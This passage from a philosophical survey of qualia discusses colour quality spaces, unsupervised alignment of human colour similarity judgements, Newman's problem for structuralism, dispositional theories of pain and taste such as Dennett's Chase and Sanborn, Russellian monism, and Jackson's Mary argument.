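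The result is a quality space. Paßler and Doerig (2024), in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, describe several. Hues form a ring because red and violet, though at opposite ends of the rainbow, look fairly alike, with the purples between them. Adding dimensions for lightness and vividness turns the ring into a solid. Musical pitches form a spiral. Smell has proved harder to map. In 1916 Hans Henning arranged smells in a prism with six primary smells at its corners, but he and two collaborators had picked the six on a walk through a botanical garden, and critics objected that starting with six primaries had biased the result. Researchers still disagree about how many dimensions smell has.

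### A quality as a place

The philosophers Austen Clark and David Rosenthal proposed that a felt quality's place in a quality space makes it the quality it is. Clark suggested that the best definition of "orange" would be something like "a reddish yellow, equally similar to red and to yellow", with further clauses about turquoise and other colours. Lyre quotes him as writing, "Qualitative properties seem to be intrinsic properties, but they are not."

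Lyre's neurophenomenal structuralism adds the claim that relations among colour experiences mirror relations among neural states, possibly in V4, an area of the visual cortex. A 2009 study found patterns of activity there with the same similarity structure as colour space. The mirroring can be many-to-one, with different neural states corresponding to the same place in colour space. The claim about the brain makes Lyre's structuralism a physicalist theory of which felt character an experience has.

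Lyre argues that if colour qualities were intrinsic, and so unrelated, we could not explain why some colours resemble others. But intrinsic properties can be related. One stone can have twice the mass of another simply because of the mass each has. Likewise, someone who thinks colour qualities are intrinsic can say that red and orange look alike because of how each looks. This person and Lyre agree about the similarities but disagree about whether the similarities depend on the qualities or the reverse.

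Lyre's argument from the limits of perception is better. People can distinguish millions of colours when they see them together but cannot identify them one at a time, as with red-17 and the rose. This suggests that the visual system mostly registers differences, but it doesn't show that felt character consists of them, since people may see the exact shade of the rose and then be unable to remember it.

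The proposal also has a consequence that Lyre accepts and calls holism. If blue is the quality at certain distances from all the others, then a man who cannot tell red from green must also experience blue differently from other people, even if he sorts blue things from yellow things exactly as they do. Many people would expect his blue to be the same as everyone else's.

### Lopsided and symmetrical spaces

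Whether a place can identify a quality depends on the shape of the space. For the three colours on the map, we can calculate how much each possible rearrangement of A, B and C among their positions changes the distances between them. For each pair, we square the difference between the old and new distances, then add up the results. If A and B swap, for example, the distance between A and C goes from 2.5 to 2 and the distance between B and C goes from 2 to 2.5, so the total is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

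| Rearrangement | Mismatch if the distances are 1, 2 and 2.5 | Mismatch if all the distances are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Every point stays where it is | 0 | 0 |
| A and B swap | 0.5 | 0 |
| A and C swap | 2 | 0 |
| B and C swap | 4.5 | 0 |
| A moves to B, B to C, C to A | 3.5 | 0 |
| A moves to C, C to B, B to A | 3.5 | 0 |

In the lopsided triangle, any rearrangement that moves a point changes at least one of the distances, so each point has a description that fits no other. For example, A is the point at a distance of 1 from one of the others and 2.5 from the other. In the equilateral triangle, all six rearrangements preserve the distances, so any structural description of A also fits B and C.

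C. L. Hardin argued that human colour space is asymmetrical, so careful tests of behaviour would reveal an inverted spectrum. If lemons looked vivid blue to Invert, she would judge them to be closer to black than Nonvert does, since vivid blues are darker than vivid yellows. If her inversion instead left lightness unchanged, lemons would look light blue to her. Light blues are pale, so she would judge a lemon to be less vivid and closer to white than he does.

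This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that human colours could be swapped undetectably. It is less effective against small shifts, because variation in people's judgements could hide them. It also depends on human colour experience being asymmetrical. Two of Block's imaginary creatures with symmetrical colour experience could be inverted relative to each other and still make exactly the same comparisons. The LessWrong post *inverting qualia with group theory* treats a colour as three numbers, for red, green and blue, and an inversion as a reordering of the numbers. If some creature's colour space were a cube with those three numbers as its axes, swapping red and blue would preserve every distance.

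A structuralist can look for further relations that break the symmetry in such creatures, such as a tendency of one colour and not its counterpart to seem warm. If there are none, she can deny that there is any fact about whether two of the creatures are inverted relative to each other. She can still allow for inversion within one life. If a creature's colours swapped overnight, its experience of a tomato today would be very unlike its experience of a tomato yesterday, and that dissimilarity is part of the structure. But she must then admit that, for a single creature, the structure determines that its red and its blue differ but not which is which. A believer in intrinsic qualities will say that the creature can tell by looking.

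In *Principal bundle geometry of qualia* (2026), Oizumi, Lim and Kanai suggest that the senses feel different from one another because the brain encodes them with different symmetries. Hue has the symmetry of a circle, which stays the same when rotated, and pitch has that of a line, which stays the same when shifted along its length. These are symmetries in how neural networks respond when their input changes, and the paper acknowledges that perceptual spaces themselves have pronounced asymmetries. Structuralists need those asymmetries to distinguish particular colours, because every rotation of a perfect circle preserves the distances between its points. Circular symmetry might help to explain how hue differs from pitch, but not how red differs from green. The paper takes no position on whether qualia are intrinsic or relational.

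### Matching colours without labels

Scientists had usually compared two people's colour spaces by matching one person's red with the other's red and checking whether the distances between colours agreed. This assumes that the two reds correspond, which is part of what is in question. In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) looked for the best match between colour spaces without specifying in advance which colours corresponded.

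The researchers recruited volunteers online and excluded those who were inattentive or answered inconsistently. This left 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who were colour-blind, nearly all of them probably red-green colour-blind. In each trial, a volunteer saw two coloured discs for a quarter of a second and rated how different they looked. The 93 colours made 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself. Nobody judged more than 162 pairs, so the researchers pooled the ratings of 128 people at a time and compared the pooled groups.

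The computer received two tables of distances, D and D′, with no colour names. It looked for the match that minimised a quantity set out in the team's earlier paper, *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (2024):

> Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl

D_ij is the distance between colours i and j in one group, D′_kl is the distance between colours k and l in the other, and Γ_ik is the weight given to pairing i with k. This is the same sum of squared mismatches as in the triangle, except that the match can divide a colour among several partners. Since the search can get stuck on a poor solution, the researchers ran it 200 times for each comparison and kept the match with the lowest total. They checked how many colours were paired correctly only after choosing that match. They repeated the procedure with 20 random pairs of groups and averaged the results.

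| Groups compared | Right colour ranked first | Right colour in the top three | Right colour in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Expected by chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

Human colour space is therefore asymmetrical enough for distances alone to identify most colours at least roughly, as Hardin's argument requires. Distances alone failed to match the typical group's colours with the colour-blind group's, although the older method, which keeps the colour labels, would have found the two groups fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.66 between their distances. Reds and greens lay close together in the colour-blind group's space and far apart in the typical group's, which probably prevented the match. The groups' slightly different rating scales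 might have contributed a little, but we would expect this difference from red-green colour blindness.

The study provides less evidence about individuals. If a few members of a group had unusual colour spaces, pooling the group's judgements would have hidden them. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that comparing two people would take more than 4,000 judgements from each.

### Why the same structure might feel different

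Judgements of similarity may depend on what people know as well as on how things look. Someone who knows that orange comes between red and yellow might let this affect her ratings, and Kawakita and colleagues accept that their data may include such influences. In *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, a commentary on a similar study of children and adults, the vision scientists Bosten and Franklin (2025) said it was unclear what, if anything, the study's results could reveal about colour qualia. They attributed its apparent age differences to noisier answers from the younger children.

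Under the same method, similarity structures can also match where few people would infer a matching feel. Kawakita and colleagues found that large language models, which learn from text, can produce a colour similarity structure that aligns with that of people with typical vision. They do not conclude that the models experience colour, and they regard matching structure as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences.

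Hardin's argument rules out rearranging our colours among themselves, but someone's colour experiences could still all be unlike ours and resemble one another in the same pattern, as two triangles can have the same sides without sharing any points. Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, holds that two people could see every colour differently while the structure of their experience stayed the same. Clark and Lyre must call this description confused, since on their view nothing else can differ once the relations are fixed. Even if every similarity judgement faithfully reported how things look, such judgements couldn't settle the matter, because both sides expect the two people to make the same ones.

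A match may also not be necessary. Kawakita and colleagues conjecture that people whose structures don't match must have different experiences. But two people might see colours the same way yet give different weight to lightness when rating how similar colours are.

### Newman's problem

In 1927 Bertrand Russell claimed that science tells us only about the structure of the physical world. The mathematician Max Newman replied the next year that knowing only the structure is knowing hardly anything. We can stipulate that a penny and a nickel stand in a relation called "distance 1", the nickel and a dime in "distance 2", and the penny and the dime in "distance 2.5". The coins now have the structure of a lopsided triangle, though nothing about them has changed. In mathematics a relation is a set of pairs, or of longer lists, and we can group any things into pairs. So if we say only that some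 things stand in relations with a certain structure, we say little more than that there are enough of them.

Structuralism about felt character faces the same problem, as Kleiner explains in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*. If the claim is only that some relations give colour qualities the structure of a certain solid, any collection with the right number of qualities satisfies it, whatever those qualities are like.

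Russell wrote to Newman that he had not really meant what he had said. He had assumed that we are directly acquainted with the relations of space and time as well as with structure. Lyre gives a similar answer about the brain. If someone taps your arm in two places, one after the other, the signals also travel along separate nerve fibres, one after the other, so these relations in the world reappear in the nervous system. Kleiner points out that this concerns how a brain can represent the world, whereas his own question is what a theorist's claim about the structure of experience means.

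Chalmers favours another reply, that only natural relations count, which excludes the stipulated distances between the coins. Kleiner objects that scientists' views about which relations are natural may change. Kleiner also argues that experiences do not come with mathematical relations, so we would still have to say what connects a natural relation to a mathematical one.

Kleiner's own solution is to require something in experience that corresponds to each relation. When you see two shades of red together, he says, you may also experience their similarity. A mathematical relation belongs to the structure of experience only if there is a felt property of this sort that persists through exactly those changes of experience that preserve the relation. Stipulation cannot produce such a property. A relation that every rearrangement disturbs cannot meet this requirement. Kleiner can still accept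 lopsided spaces, which give each quality its own place, because he allows several relations to exclude all rearrangements jointly. In the triangle, "differing by 1" holds only between A and B, so swapping those two preserves it. Each of the other two distances is likewise preserved by swapping its own pair of points, but the three relations together keep every point in place.

### Felt similarities

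The simplest answer to Newman's objection is to specify the relation by saying that distances in colour space measure how alike two colours look. But how alike they look seems to be a matter of felt character too, so the structuralist would be specifying felt character in terms of felt character. Kleiner's solution has the same problem, since it relies on experienced similarity.

Clark's account suggests a way to avoid both the circle and Newman's problem. He takes discrimination as basic and treats similarity as a failure to discriminate. This avoids the circle because we can find out whether an animal can tell two lights apart without assuming that either light looks any way to it. Shoemaker's functional definition of similarity, which relies on beliefs about objects, would serve the same purpose. Newman's problem also disappears, because telling two lights apart is a particular relation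 and not just any set of pairs. But structuralism then becomes a version of functionalism, and discrimination doesn't seem to require experience, since an instrument in a paint shop can discriminate thousands of shades and presumably has no experience.

Lyre accepts that his theory explains only which character a conscious state has, not when a state is conscious. He attributes the state's being conscious to some general mechanism in the brain. Like Lycan, he therefore needs a second theory to explain why anyone feels the quality, and if that theory is functional, the absent qualia objection applies to it.

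A structuralist could instead accept the circularity. Just as Lewis defined pain and distress together, the structuralist could define the colour qualities together with the similarities between them. Her claim would not be trivial, because it would still rule out Allen's two people. But Lewis's method removed every mental term from the definition, whereas hers would keep felt similarity. She would explain how felt qualities depend on one another without saying what they are in non-mental terms.

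### Structure inside a single quality

*Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* (2026) uses the term "inter-phenomenal" for structures that relate one experience to others. Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, instead describes the structure within a single experience, which it identifies with a structure of causes and effects in the system that has the experience. On this theory, red has its own internal structure, and its distance from orange follows from the internal structures of both rather than defining red.

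So far the theory's supporters have worked this out best for the experience of space. In *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (2026), Grasso, Hendren and Tononi say that a visible region feels extended because it includes smaller regions, lies within larger ones, overlaps its neighbours, and combines with them into further regions. They argue that a grid of connected neurons has causes and effects related in corresponding ways. Colour is much harder, because introspection reveals no parts in redness. They propose, as a speculation, that small, densely connected groups of neurons specify a structure for each colour, which they call a kernel. Present computers cannot work out such structures for real neurons.

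Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026), in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, suggest that the theory also answers Newman, because the internal structure of each quality grounds its relations to the others. Kleiner, however, uses the theory as a prime example of Newman's problem, because it assigns a mathematical structure to a system without saying which felt features the parts of that structure stand for. Each side has a point. The theory's relations are causal, and nobody can make one coin affect another by stipulation. Its supporters also say which felt feature goes with which causal relation for space, but they can't yet do so for colour, and Hendren and colleagues call the colour kernel a placeholder.

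They propose to fill the gap with maps like Kawakita's, by looking for a feature of the kernels that reproduces the similarities people report. That would be useful evidence, but it wouldn't settle the case of Allen's two people, because if two different sets of kernels yielded the same similarities, the map would support both equally. Other evidence would have to come from intervening in the brain. Grasso and colleagues predict that changing the connections between neurons should change an experience even if the neurons' activity stays much the same. In the case of space, people should perceive distances as distorted. They have no comparable prediction yet about how changing a kernel would alter the look of red.

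## Identifying felt character with dispositions to react

A map of colour similarities leaves out much of what colours do to people and animals. Dennett's *Qualia Disqualified* (1991) describes experiments by the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey in which rhesus monkeys preferred light from the blue-green end of the spectrum and became agitated when they had to stay in red light. People react to red in similar ways, and each person also has her own associations with it, perhaps with strawberries or a football shirt. Some philosophers hold that how red looks to someone consists entirely in what it makes her ready to think and do.

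### Triggers and manifestations

A disposition is a readiness to do something when the conditions are right. A wine glass is fragile, for example, because it would break if someone struck it. The blow is the trigger and the breaking is the manifestation. The glass is fragile even if it sits in a cupboard for a century without breaking.

Sometimes the trigger occurs without the manifestation. A fragile glass packed in foam can survive a blow, and philosophers say the foam masks its fragility. A "fink" removes the disposition just as the trigger arrives. For example, a safety device might cut the current in a wire whenever anyone touched it, so the wire would be live until then but would never shock anyone.

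Lewis defined pain by its typical causes and effects. A dispositional account concentrates on the effects, or whatever a state makes a person ready to do. It can include reactions peculiar to one person, which common-sense platitudes about pain leave out. Unlike behaviourism, it can count thoughts and memories as manifestations of pain, as well as wincing. But there is no sharp line between dispositional and functional accounts. In *Phenomenal roles*, Gozzano (2021) calls his dispositional account of pain a form of functionalism, and it covers pain's causes as well as its effects.

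### Dennett's complexes of dispositions

Most people feel uneasy when they see a snake. One explanation is that the sight of a snake produces a special quality, snake-yuckiness, and people react to this quality with unease. Dennett instead attributes the unease to innate biases in our nervous systems, since reshaped by culture and experience, that release adrenaline, prepare the body to fight or flee, and call up thoughts of danger. He thinks the first explanation only seems to explain the unease, because we learn nothing from it about the quality except that it makes people uneasy. A realist about qualia will answer that she also knows how the quality feels.

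Dennett imagines a critic called Otto, who is looking at what seems to be a pink ring. Otto wants to talk about how the pink looks to him right now, apart from anything it disposes him to do. Dennett replies that Otto is picking out his own complex of innate and learned dispositions, whether he realises it or not.

To show how much such a complex can explain, Dennett asks what it was like for churchgoers in Leipzig in 1725 to hear a new Bach cantata. They had grown up with the hymn tunes Bach built it on, whereas we grew up with Mozart and the Beatles. If the main theme of a lost cantata happened to match the first seven notes of "Rudolph the Red-Nosed Reindeer", nobody who knew the song could hear the cantata as the Leipzigers would have. But we could list the differences between their dispositions and ours, and Dennett thinks this would leave no mystery about what it was like for them.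 The example makes it plausible that associations are part of how music sounds to people. However, the list covers only the differences between the two audiences, so if an oboe sounds much the same to both, a realist can still ask what that shared sound consists in.

Dennett also needs to explain why the look of red-17 is so hard to put into words. In *Quining Qualia* (1988), he compares it to a Jell-O box that the spies Julius and Ethel Rosenberg tore in two so that two contacts could recognise each other by fitting the halves together. The torn edge is too intricate to describe, so the only practical way to specify its shape is to hold up the other half and say "the shape that fits this". Similarly, our visual systems may respond to a property of surfaces so complicated that we can refer to it only as the property they respond to.

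On this view, qualities are hard to describe only in practice, and training can help. The note from a guitar's lowest open string may at first seem to have no parts. Plucking the string while touching it lightly at its midpoint produces a purer note an octave higher, and a listener who then plucks the open string again can hear the higher note within the lower one. Dennett argues that the complexity was there from the start, since it was what allowed the listener to recognise the sound as a guitar's.

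In 1988 Dennett concluded that there are no qualia, yet in 1991 he told Otto what qualia are. The two statements are compatible if the first concerns ineffable, intrinsic, private properties and the second concerns what people like Otto are really referring to. Dennett regarded the choice between denying qualia and redefining them as largely tactical. (Frankish's zero qualia are dispositional too, but only because they dispose us to judge that we have classic qualia.)

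Dennett also accepts that our color comparisons differ from a computer's only in drawing on a vastly more complicated set of dispositions, which many people would regard as a refutation of his view. He imagines a computer whose camera registers the red of Santa Claus's suit as red number 172. The computer has stored the red of the American flag as number 163, so it subtracts one number from the other and reports that Santa's red is deeper. Anyone who doubts that Block's China-body system feels pain will likewise doubt that this computer experiences red.

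One might also hesitate to count every disposition as part of how a colour looks. If the look of pink is the sum of a person's dispositions to react to it, then it changes slightly whenever she learns a new word for a shade of pink. Dennett can reply that pink then looks the same to her in most ways and different in one, and that there is no further question about whether its real look has changed.

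### Availability to thought, and care for the body

Other philosophers pick out a smaller set of dispositions. Peter Carruthers argued in 2000 that a perception is conscious if it sits in a short-term store from which it can cause thoughts about itself, such as the thought that something looks red to me, even if no such thought occurs. He also held that what a state represents depends partly on what the rest of the mind can do with it. A mind that can think about its own experiences can treat a perception of red as an experience of red, so the perception comes to represent both the colour and the experience. He held that this second content gives the perception its subjective feel.

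One objection is that an unused ability seems unable to affect how things feel at the moment. Carruthers could answer that the ability gives the perception its second content whether or not the perceiver uses it. The theory also implies that creatures with no concept of experience feel nothing, which is hard to believe about babies. Carruthers later gave the theory up. O'Dea (2007), in *A Higher-order, Dispositional Theory of Qualia*, appeals to inner perception instead of thought. He notes that theories of this family usually explain only what makes a state conscious, as Lycan's does. He proposes that qualia are how our sensory states appear to an inner sense.

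Gozzano considers only bodily pain. He says that a pain has three features that make it the pain it is:

- its intensity, from slight to unbearable
- its location, which may be a point, an area or a volume of the body
- its dynamics, such as burning or throbbing

Pain has two further roles. Stimuli that stand out and signal possible damage cause it, and it causes what Gozzano calls self-care, which includes attending to the place that hurts, protecting it and rubbing it. Stronger pain prompts more care, and the care goes to where the pain seems to be, so people with phantom pain attend to a limb they no longer have.

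Some philosophers argue that accounts like this are circular. If every property is only a readiness to bring about other properties, then nothing determines what any of them is. Gozzano replies that the scale of pain has two fixed ends, the mildest pain, perhaps an itch, and a pain that no further stimulus could make worse. These ends anchor the scale, just as zero anchors the natural numbers by being the only one with no predecessor.

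The ends of the scale give each intensity its own place, much as unequal sides give each corner of a triangle its own description. But the scales for warmth and hunger presumably have ends too, so Gozzano needs salient stimuli and self-care to explain why this is the scale of pain. He describes both as felt states, so he, like the structuralist who takes felt similarity for granted, does not define pain in non-mental terms. He also recognises that the roles alone do not show that pain is physical, since we can conceive of an angel whose pains have an intensity and a location.

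### Chase and Sanborn

A person's dislike of a taste seems to be distinct from the taste itself. Dennett challenges this with a story about two coffee tasters at Maxwell House, whose job is to keep the flavour constant from year to year. After six years Mr Chase confesses that he no longer enjoys the coffee. He says it tastes the same as it always did, but he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer likes that taste. Mr Sanborn doesn't enjoy the coffee now either, but he says his preferences haven't changed. He thinks something has gone wrong with his taste buds, or another part of the system that analyses tastes, so the coffee no longer tastes to him as it did.

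| Has the way the coffee tastes to him changed? | Have his standards changed? | Whose story is this? |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Chase's |
| Yes | No | Sanborn's |
| Yes | Yes | Neither's, though it could be true of either |
| No | No | Neither's, since he would still like the coffee |

Either man could be wrong about himself. The taste of the coffee may have changed for Chase too gradually for him to notice. Sanborn may be misremembering, like someone who returns to his old classroom and finds the desks much smaller than he remembers. For either man, the taste and his reaction to it may also both have changed, in any proportion.

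If Chase can't recognise a coffee in a blind tasting a few minutes after first sipping it, we should not trust his claim about the past six years. If he does very well and knows a great deal about styles of coffee, that supports his story about becoming more sophisticated. A fault early in the nerve pathways from Sanborn's tongue would support Sanborn's story. But each man's words and behaviour depend on both how the coffee tastes to him and how he reacts to that taste, so behaviour can distinguish only large changes in one from large changes in the other. If Chase's coffee now tasted very slightly different to him, and his standards had changed slightly less than he thought, no tasting would reveal it.

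Dennett then describes a case in which he thinks even complete knowledge of the brain would not help. Surgeons rewire Chase's taste buds so that sugar tastes salty to him. In time he adapts and passes every test as he would have before the operation. Physiologists discover that he adapted through a change in the process that compares present tastes with remembered ones. Perhaps sugar still tastes salty to him, and his altered memory prevents him from noticing. Or perhaps the comparison happens before he experiences the taste, so sugar tastes sweet to him again. Chase can't tell which is true, and the physiologists can't either unless they know at what point in the process the taste becomes an experience.

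Dennett infers that Chase has no special access to whether his qualia have stayed the same. Without tests, Chase's opinion is worth no more than his opinion about whether the room is as warm as it used to be. Dennett suspects that it was a mistake to separate the taste from Chase's reactions. Chase's wife tells him that adding the dislike changes the experience. If she is right, the taste is not an intrinsic property, because it depends partly on how he responds. Dennett concludes that we have no reason to believe in an intrinsic taste in addition to the dispositions.

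A realist can reply that an undetectable difference may still be a difference. An oak had either an odd or an even number of leaves last Tuesday, though nobody counted them and nobody can find out now. Dennett considers the reply that there must be a right answer about the taste, and compares the case to experiments in which people wore goggles that turned everything upside down. After some days, they could ski and cycle through traffic. Dennett reports that the better they had adapted, the more they tended to reject the question whether the world looked the right way up again or they had got used to seeing it upside down. He thinks the question has no answer, because seeing things the right way up consists of many separate habits of reaction, only some of which had adapted.

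The realist's example of the oak leaves shows that there can be facts we have no evidence for, but we know what it would be for the number of leaves to be even. Dennett complains that nobody has said what it would be for the taste to change on its own. A physicalist who identifies the taste with a particular neural state can say this, but she then has to justify choosing a state before the comparison with memory rather than one after it. She might appeal to a theory that works well in other cases. Chase's inability to confirm the answer by introspection would matter only if she also believed that people can't be wrong about their qualia.

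Realists therefore have to give up the idea that people know directly whether coffee tastes as it did six years ago. Few of them need it, since memory is fallible about everything else too. They can still hold that Chase knows how the coffee tastes to him now. Dennett asks why anyone would claim such knowledge if nothing follows from it. Something does seem to follow, for instance that the taste is more like burnt toast than like milk. Dennett would call this comparison one more disposition, a realist would say that Chase makes it because of how the coffee tastes, and the story of the two tasters does not settle which of them is right.

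A dispositional account can also recognise a difference between Chase and Sanborn. Dennett suggests that learning to like beer changes which flavours some people can tell apart, while for others it changes only how much they like those flavours. If Sanborn now confuses coffees he used to distinguish, and Chase does not, there is a good sense in which only Sanborn's tasting has changed.

### Pain that patients do not mind

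Pain asymbolia is a rare condition in which people seem to feel pain without reacting to it in the usual way. It typically follows damage to the insula, a region folded deep inside the cortex. Patients say that a pinprick hurts and can point to the spot, but they don't pull away, and some smile or laugh. Some also fail to react when a doctor makes threatening gestures. Nikola Grahek's book *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* made the condition well known among philosophers.

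If these patients are in pain, a person can be in pain without being ready to protect herself. Gozzano replies that they do have the disposition, but that something in their nervous systems acts as a mask or a fink and stops them from protecting themselves as usual. But a fink removes the disposition, so on his account it would remove the pain as well. A mask suits him better, though it suggests that the underlying mechanism still works, as when foam surrounds an intact glass. Brain damage seems more like melting the glass and recasting it as something tougher, which would no longer be fragile. Gozzano's reply would be more convincing if doctors could restore a patient's normal reactions by removing some interference.

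Mørch, in *Does Dispositionalism Entail Panpsychism?*, holds that the evidence suggests asymbolic pain feels different from normal pain. If so, the feeling and the reaction have changed together, as Chase's wife would expect. This reply works only if we have evidence for the change in feeling that is independent of the change in reaction. Otherwise, no case could count against the claim that the two change together. The most direct evidence would come from a patient comparing her pain now with her pain before the injury, but she would have to rely on her memory, which is no easier to check than Sanborn's.

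A third reading treats ordinary pain as having two parts. The patients keep the sensation, including its location and sharpness, but lose its unpleasantness. This seems the most natural reading of what patients say and do. Morphine seems to separate the same two parts, which Lycan's theory treats differently. The reading counts against any view on which pain is simply a readiness to protect oneself. It does not refute Dennett's view, because the patients still have many other dispositions, such as those to locate the pinprick and say that it hurts. No patient could report a feeling separated from all dispositions, because she would have to be disposed to report it.

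Disorders of colour vision raise the question of which dispositions matter. Dennett describes a patient to whom everything on his left looked grey, while things on his right had their normal colours. He could not name colours on the left, but nobody checked whether he could sort them. Another patient could sort and match colours without error but could not name them, and he was unaware that anything was wrong. If someone can sort colours without being able to name them, anyone who identifies the look of red with a set of dispositions has to say whether it needs both abilities. Dennett thinks we can't settle this by intuition. That is awkward for believers in intrinsic qualia, who disagree about such cases, and equally awkward for anyone who wants a definite list of the dispositions that make up the look of red.

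### Idle dispositions and present feelings

A toothache is an occurrence, whereas a disposition can exist for years without being triggered. A person in dreamless sleep is disposed to feel pain if someone pricks her, but she isn't in pain. So it seems that pain can't be the disposition.

*The Dispositional Nature of Phenomenal Properties* (Gozzano 2018) argues that felt properties are mainly the manifestations of dispositions. A sleeping person has the disposition, and her pain is what happens when a pin triggers it. This explains why pain comes and goes, but it no longer identifies pain with a disposition, since a glass's breaking is not its fragility. Calling pain the manifestation of our sensitivity to damage explains what brings pain about but leaves open what pain is. In his later article, Gozzano answers that the manifestation is itself a disposition, since pain is a readiness for self-care.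 That makes pain a disposition again, and the objection returns, because a person's readiness to rub her jaw may never be manifested, while her toothache is already occurring.

Dennett's simpler answer is that something does happen when Otto sees pink, because his brain enters a new state that gives him dispositions he didn't have a moment before. Dennett suggests that the physical difference between imagining a purple cow and imagining a green one might be as slight as a one instead of a zero in one of the brain's "registers". The switch from zero to one is an event, and everything the person is then ready to say about the cow follows from it. But we can ask whether the feel belongs to the dispositions or to the state that produces them.

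### Felt qualities as the ground of dispositions

A glass is fragile because of how its molecules are bonded. Many philosophers think every disposition needs some such ground, and that dispositions ultimately rest on categorical properties, whose nature is more than what they dispose things to do. Yet physics seems to describe only dispositions, a point also central to Chalmers's argument from structure and dynamics. As Mørch explains, all we learn from physics about charge is roughly that like charges repel and opposite charges attract. What we learn about mass is similar, for instance that massive things resist acceleration.

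Russellian monists propose that the missing categorical properties are felt qualities, or simpler properties that somehow make up felt qualities. In the first version, called Russellian panpsychism, even the smallest physical things have some kind of experience. Its supporters argue that felt qualities are the only categorical properties we know. The look of red goes along with many dispositions, such as being ready to say "red", but it doesn't seem to consist in them. If felt qualities underlie the dispositions that physics describes, it is no surprise that we can't deduce them from physics. They can also play a causal role without acting on matter from outside, because they themselves have the physical dispositions.

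Russellian monists reverse Dennett's attempt to explain feelings by dispositions, and explain dispositions by feelings or something close to them. Panpsychists then have to explain how the experiences of countless particles could add up to one person's toothache, a difficulty philosophers call the combination problem.

They also need the premise that dispositions require a ground of another kind. David Armstrong defended it by comparing things in a world of pure dispositions to travellers who are always repacking their bags and never set out. Stephen Mumford replied that a power is something actual, whether or not it is doing anything. A charged particle alone in the universe would still be charged, even with nothing to attract or repel. Mørch accepts that such replies make this defence of categorical grounds inconclusive. So a dispositionalist about pain need not infer that felt qualities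 underlie the dispositions of physics.

### Properties that are both qualities and powers

C. B. Martin and John Heil reject the contrast between qualities and dispositions because they think every property is both, and that the quality and the disposition are identical. A ball's roundness is a quality of the ball, and it is the same thing as the ball's disposition to roll. Philosophers call such properties powerful qualities. If pain is one of them, then how it feels and what it disposes us to do are a single property, which we can think about in two ways. This view differs from Russellian monism, which holds that the felt quality underlies the disposition.

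Their view answers both objections. A toothache can be a present feeling and also a readiness to act, and it needs no separate ground. But the view does not specify which feeling goes with which disposition. It implies that the dispositions someone has when she sees red-17 are identical with some quality, but it gives no method for working out what that quality is like, even from a complete list of the dispositions. Nor can it explain why a person's dispositions are felt and a glass's are not, since the glass's fragility is a powerful quality too. To that extent it only asserts an identity. Like Smart's identification of sensations with brain processes, the assertion could be true and could be the simplest account of why feelings and dispositions go together, but the evidence for it has to come from outside the theory.

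Mørch offers a more informative argument about pain. She asks readers to imagine as vividly as they can how it feels to step on a sharp nail. If that feeling makes people do something just because of how it feels, she says, we can't conceive of it making them try to get more of it. People put up with pain when they clean a wound, but they have another motive. She doesn't think this is true merely by definition, because we can think of the pain simply as "this feeling", without mentioning avoidance. Dispositionalists can use her argument, though she uses it to argue that their view leads to panpsychism as well.

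If Mørch is right, we can understand why pain leads to avoidance and don't just have to accept that it does. Her view assumes that the feeling itself produces the avoidance. She allows that we may be able to conceive of pain with other effects if external laws of nature determine what follows it. Even on her assumption, we can't work back from the disposition to the feeling, because nausea, a foul smell and an electric shock all make people try to get away. For red-17, we don't have even an intelligible connection from the feeling to a disposition. The monkeys' unease may be part of how red light feels to them, but we can easily imagine the same shade making them calm.

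## Arguments that every such description leaves something out

Someone who had never seen red could read about what causes experiences of red, what they represent, how similar red looks to other colours and how people react to it. Many philosophers think she still wouldn't know how red looks. They have built on this to argue against identifying felt character with any functional, representational or dispositional property, or with any brain state. Each argument starts from something people can't know, rule out or explain, and most end with a conclusion about what exists.

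### Mary and the tomato

Frank Jackson, who later became a representationalist, was at first a leading opponent of physicalism. Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, began with a man called Fred, who consistently sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups that look the same colour to everyone else. To Fred, the two colours are as different as yellow and blue. Jackson thought that we could learn everything about Fred's eyes, brain and behaviour without learning what the extra colour looks like. He also thought that if surgeons could give someone else Fred's visual system, people would say they were finally going to find out what it looks like.

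His better-known example involves only ordinary colours. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she learns from black-and-white television everything physical there is to know about colour vision. Jackson counts functional roles as physical facts, so Mary also knows which states track which surfaces and what each state makes people ready to do. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, set out the argument roughly as follows:

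1. Before she leaves the room, Mary knows every physical fact about other people.
2. She does not know every fact about them, because she learns something about them when she leaves.
3. So there are truths about other people that the physical account leaves out.

The argument concerns other people because a physicalist can easily accept that Mary's own experience is new, since her brain has never been in that state before. It is harder for a physicalist to explain why other people's experiences seem to have had a feature all along that she knew nothing about. Jackson adds that Mary's ignorance isn't due to a lack of imagination or intelligence. When she sees the tomato, she won't say that she could have worked out what seeing it was like by thinking harder.

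Paul Churchland objected that the argument would also refute dualism, because Mary would still learn something if a dualist had lectured her about qualia on her television. Jackson replied that such lectures would not tell her everything about qualia. She might learn from them that the qualia of yellow and blue differ almost as much as those of white and black, but she still wouldn't know what yellow or blue looks like. This reply also applies to structuralists such as Clark and Lyre, since Mary could memorise the whole map of colour similarities. They have to say that she could work out from the map how red looks, or that she learns no new fact when she sees red.

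The argument goes from a premise about what Mary knows to a conclusion about what exists. But a person can know something under one description and not under another, as when someone knows Venus as the Evening Star but not as the Morning Star. Perhaps Mary only learns a new way to think about a property she already knew.

### Knowing how

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow accepted that Mary gains something but denied that she learns a fact. On their view, known as the ability hypothesis, she gains the abilities to recognise red things by sight, to imagine red and to remember seeing it. These abilities are know-how, like knowing how to ride a bicycle, and she already knew all the facts.

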